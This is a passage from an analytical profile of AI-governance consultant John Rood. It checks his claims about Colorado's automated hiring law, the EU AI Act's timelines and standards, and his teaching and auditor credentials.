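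Choosing what to automate and setting the rules are separate tasks, which resolves most of the conflict. Rood wants departments to choose the uses, but his AI champion is a central appointee who drafts company policy. Michigan State wants leaders to manage the process, which they can do without picking every project. Some tension remains over timing. Rood's enthusiasts may never get started if staff have to wait for a policy before they experiment, but experimenting without one is what the university warns about.

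### Innovation and regulation

Rood said that a poorly designed governance policy holds back innovation, while a well-conceived one "manages that trade-off". He admitted that more governance means more process, and said the right amount depends on the industry, so a hospital needs a different programme from a toymaker. His view that design makes the difference is sensible but hard to test, because anyone can call a policy badly designed after it has got in the way. His practical advice is more useful. He said many companies had treated AI policy like a sexual harassment policy, defining the bad thing and banning it, and that this doesn't suit a tool they also want people to use.

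In 2023, Rood expected federal regulation soon, but he told Smith that he no longer does. He has been right so far, and the new rules on hiring software are still coming from the states.

Colorado, one of the states he named, has since passed a new law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains the rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November. If an employer looks at an AI score before or while making a hiring decision, Colorado presumes that the score materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that someone with enough time, expertise and authority reviewed substantial other information.

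Colorado's law reaches much further than New York City's, which leaves out scores that count no more than an interview. In Colorado, a manager who interviews every candidate but also sees the AI score must be able to prove that the manager's review took place. When the law covers a tool, the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days and, if the candidate asks for a human review, finish it within 45. Staney mentions no annual bias audit among these duties, so Colorado may bring Proceptual more work in training and record-keeping than in auditing.

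Employers have some time to prepare. As of December 3, 2026, the rules were not yet final, and a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation.

Rood claimed that nobody could yet comply with the EU AI Act because it required companies to file paperwork with offices that did not exist. This was a fair point about high-risk systems, but not about the whole Act. Companies could comply with its bans on certain uses of AI and its duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. The filing duties were not yet due.

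Rood said the EU had already moved the deadline back, but in late 2025 the delay was only a proposal. It has since become law. Stan (2026), in *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools*, reports that the duties for high-risk systems, which include software for screening applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots that interact with candidates, took effect on August 2, 2026, so employers can't put off all compliance until the end of 2027.

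Rood also expected the EU to list ISO 42001, and possibly the NIST framework and one from the OECD, among the standards that create a presumption of compliance. EU law reserves that status for standards that a European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request, so none of the three could qualify as it stands. A client who buys ISO certification to comply with EU law would therefore not get that presumption.

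Rood also did not correct a mistake by Smith, who had heard that the Act would apply if an EU citizen tripped on a pavement abroad that a local council inspected with AI. Rood replied that the law was as broad as Smith said. The Act can apply to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems' output is used there, but it does not apply just because the person affected is an EU citizen. The description Rood went on to give was closer to this.

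### Teaching and credentials

In 2025, Rood began teaching the Michigan State course, a two-day programme for executives at the business school's centre in Troy, Michigan. On the first afternoon he covers AI strategy, including how AI affects staff and company culture, and on the second he has each participant draft a five-step plan for introducing AI. Cheri Speier-Pero, an emeritus professor, teaches the session on governance. The university lists registration as closed.

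Rood told Smith that he hoped to launch an eight-week course in AI governance at Michigan State University in January 2026. There is no sign that it opened. Bisk, which runs online courses with the university, announced four on AI and analytics for autumn 2026, none of them about governance, and did not mention Rood. In November the university's executive education home page didn't mention the course either, but it names hardly any individual courses. The course may have run earlier in the year or under another title.

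According to Rood's biography on Careers in Government, a jobs site, he also teaches AI governance and safety at the University of Chicago. So far, this claim rests on his biographies. The university names Arnab Bose as the instructor of its enterprise AI course and James Janega as a guest speaker. Rood may teach in another programme, or the instructor could have changed, since the university tells applicants in *Enterprise AI for Tech Leaders* to ask an adviser who currently teaches the course.

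The same biography calls Rood a "Certified AI Systems Auditor" without naming the body that certified him, and others describe him as an ISO 42001 lead auditor. No public record from an issuing body has turned up for either credential. People usually earn a lead auditor certificate by taking a course and passing an exam. It would show that Rood had studied how to audit against the standard, but it would not authorise Proceptual to certify anyone.
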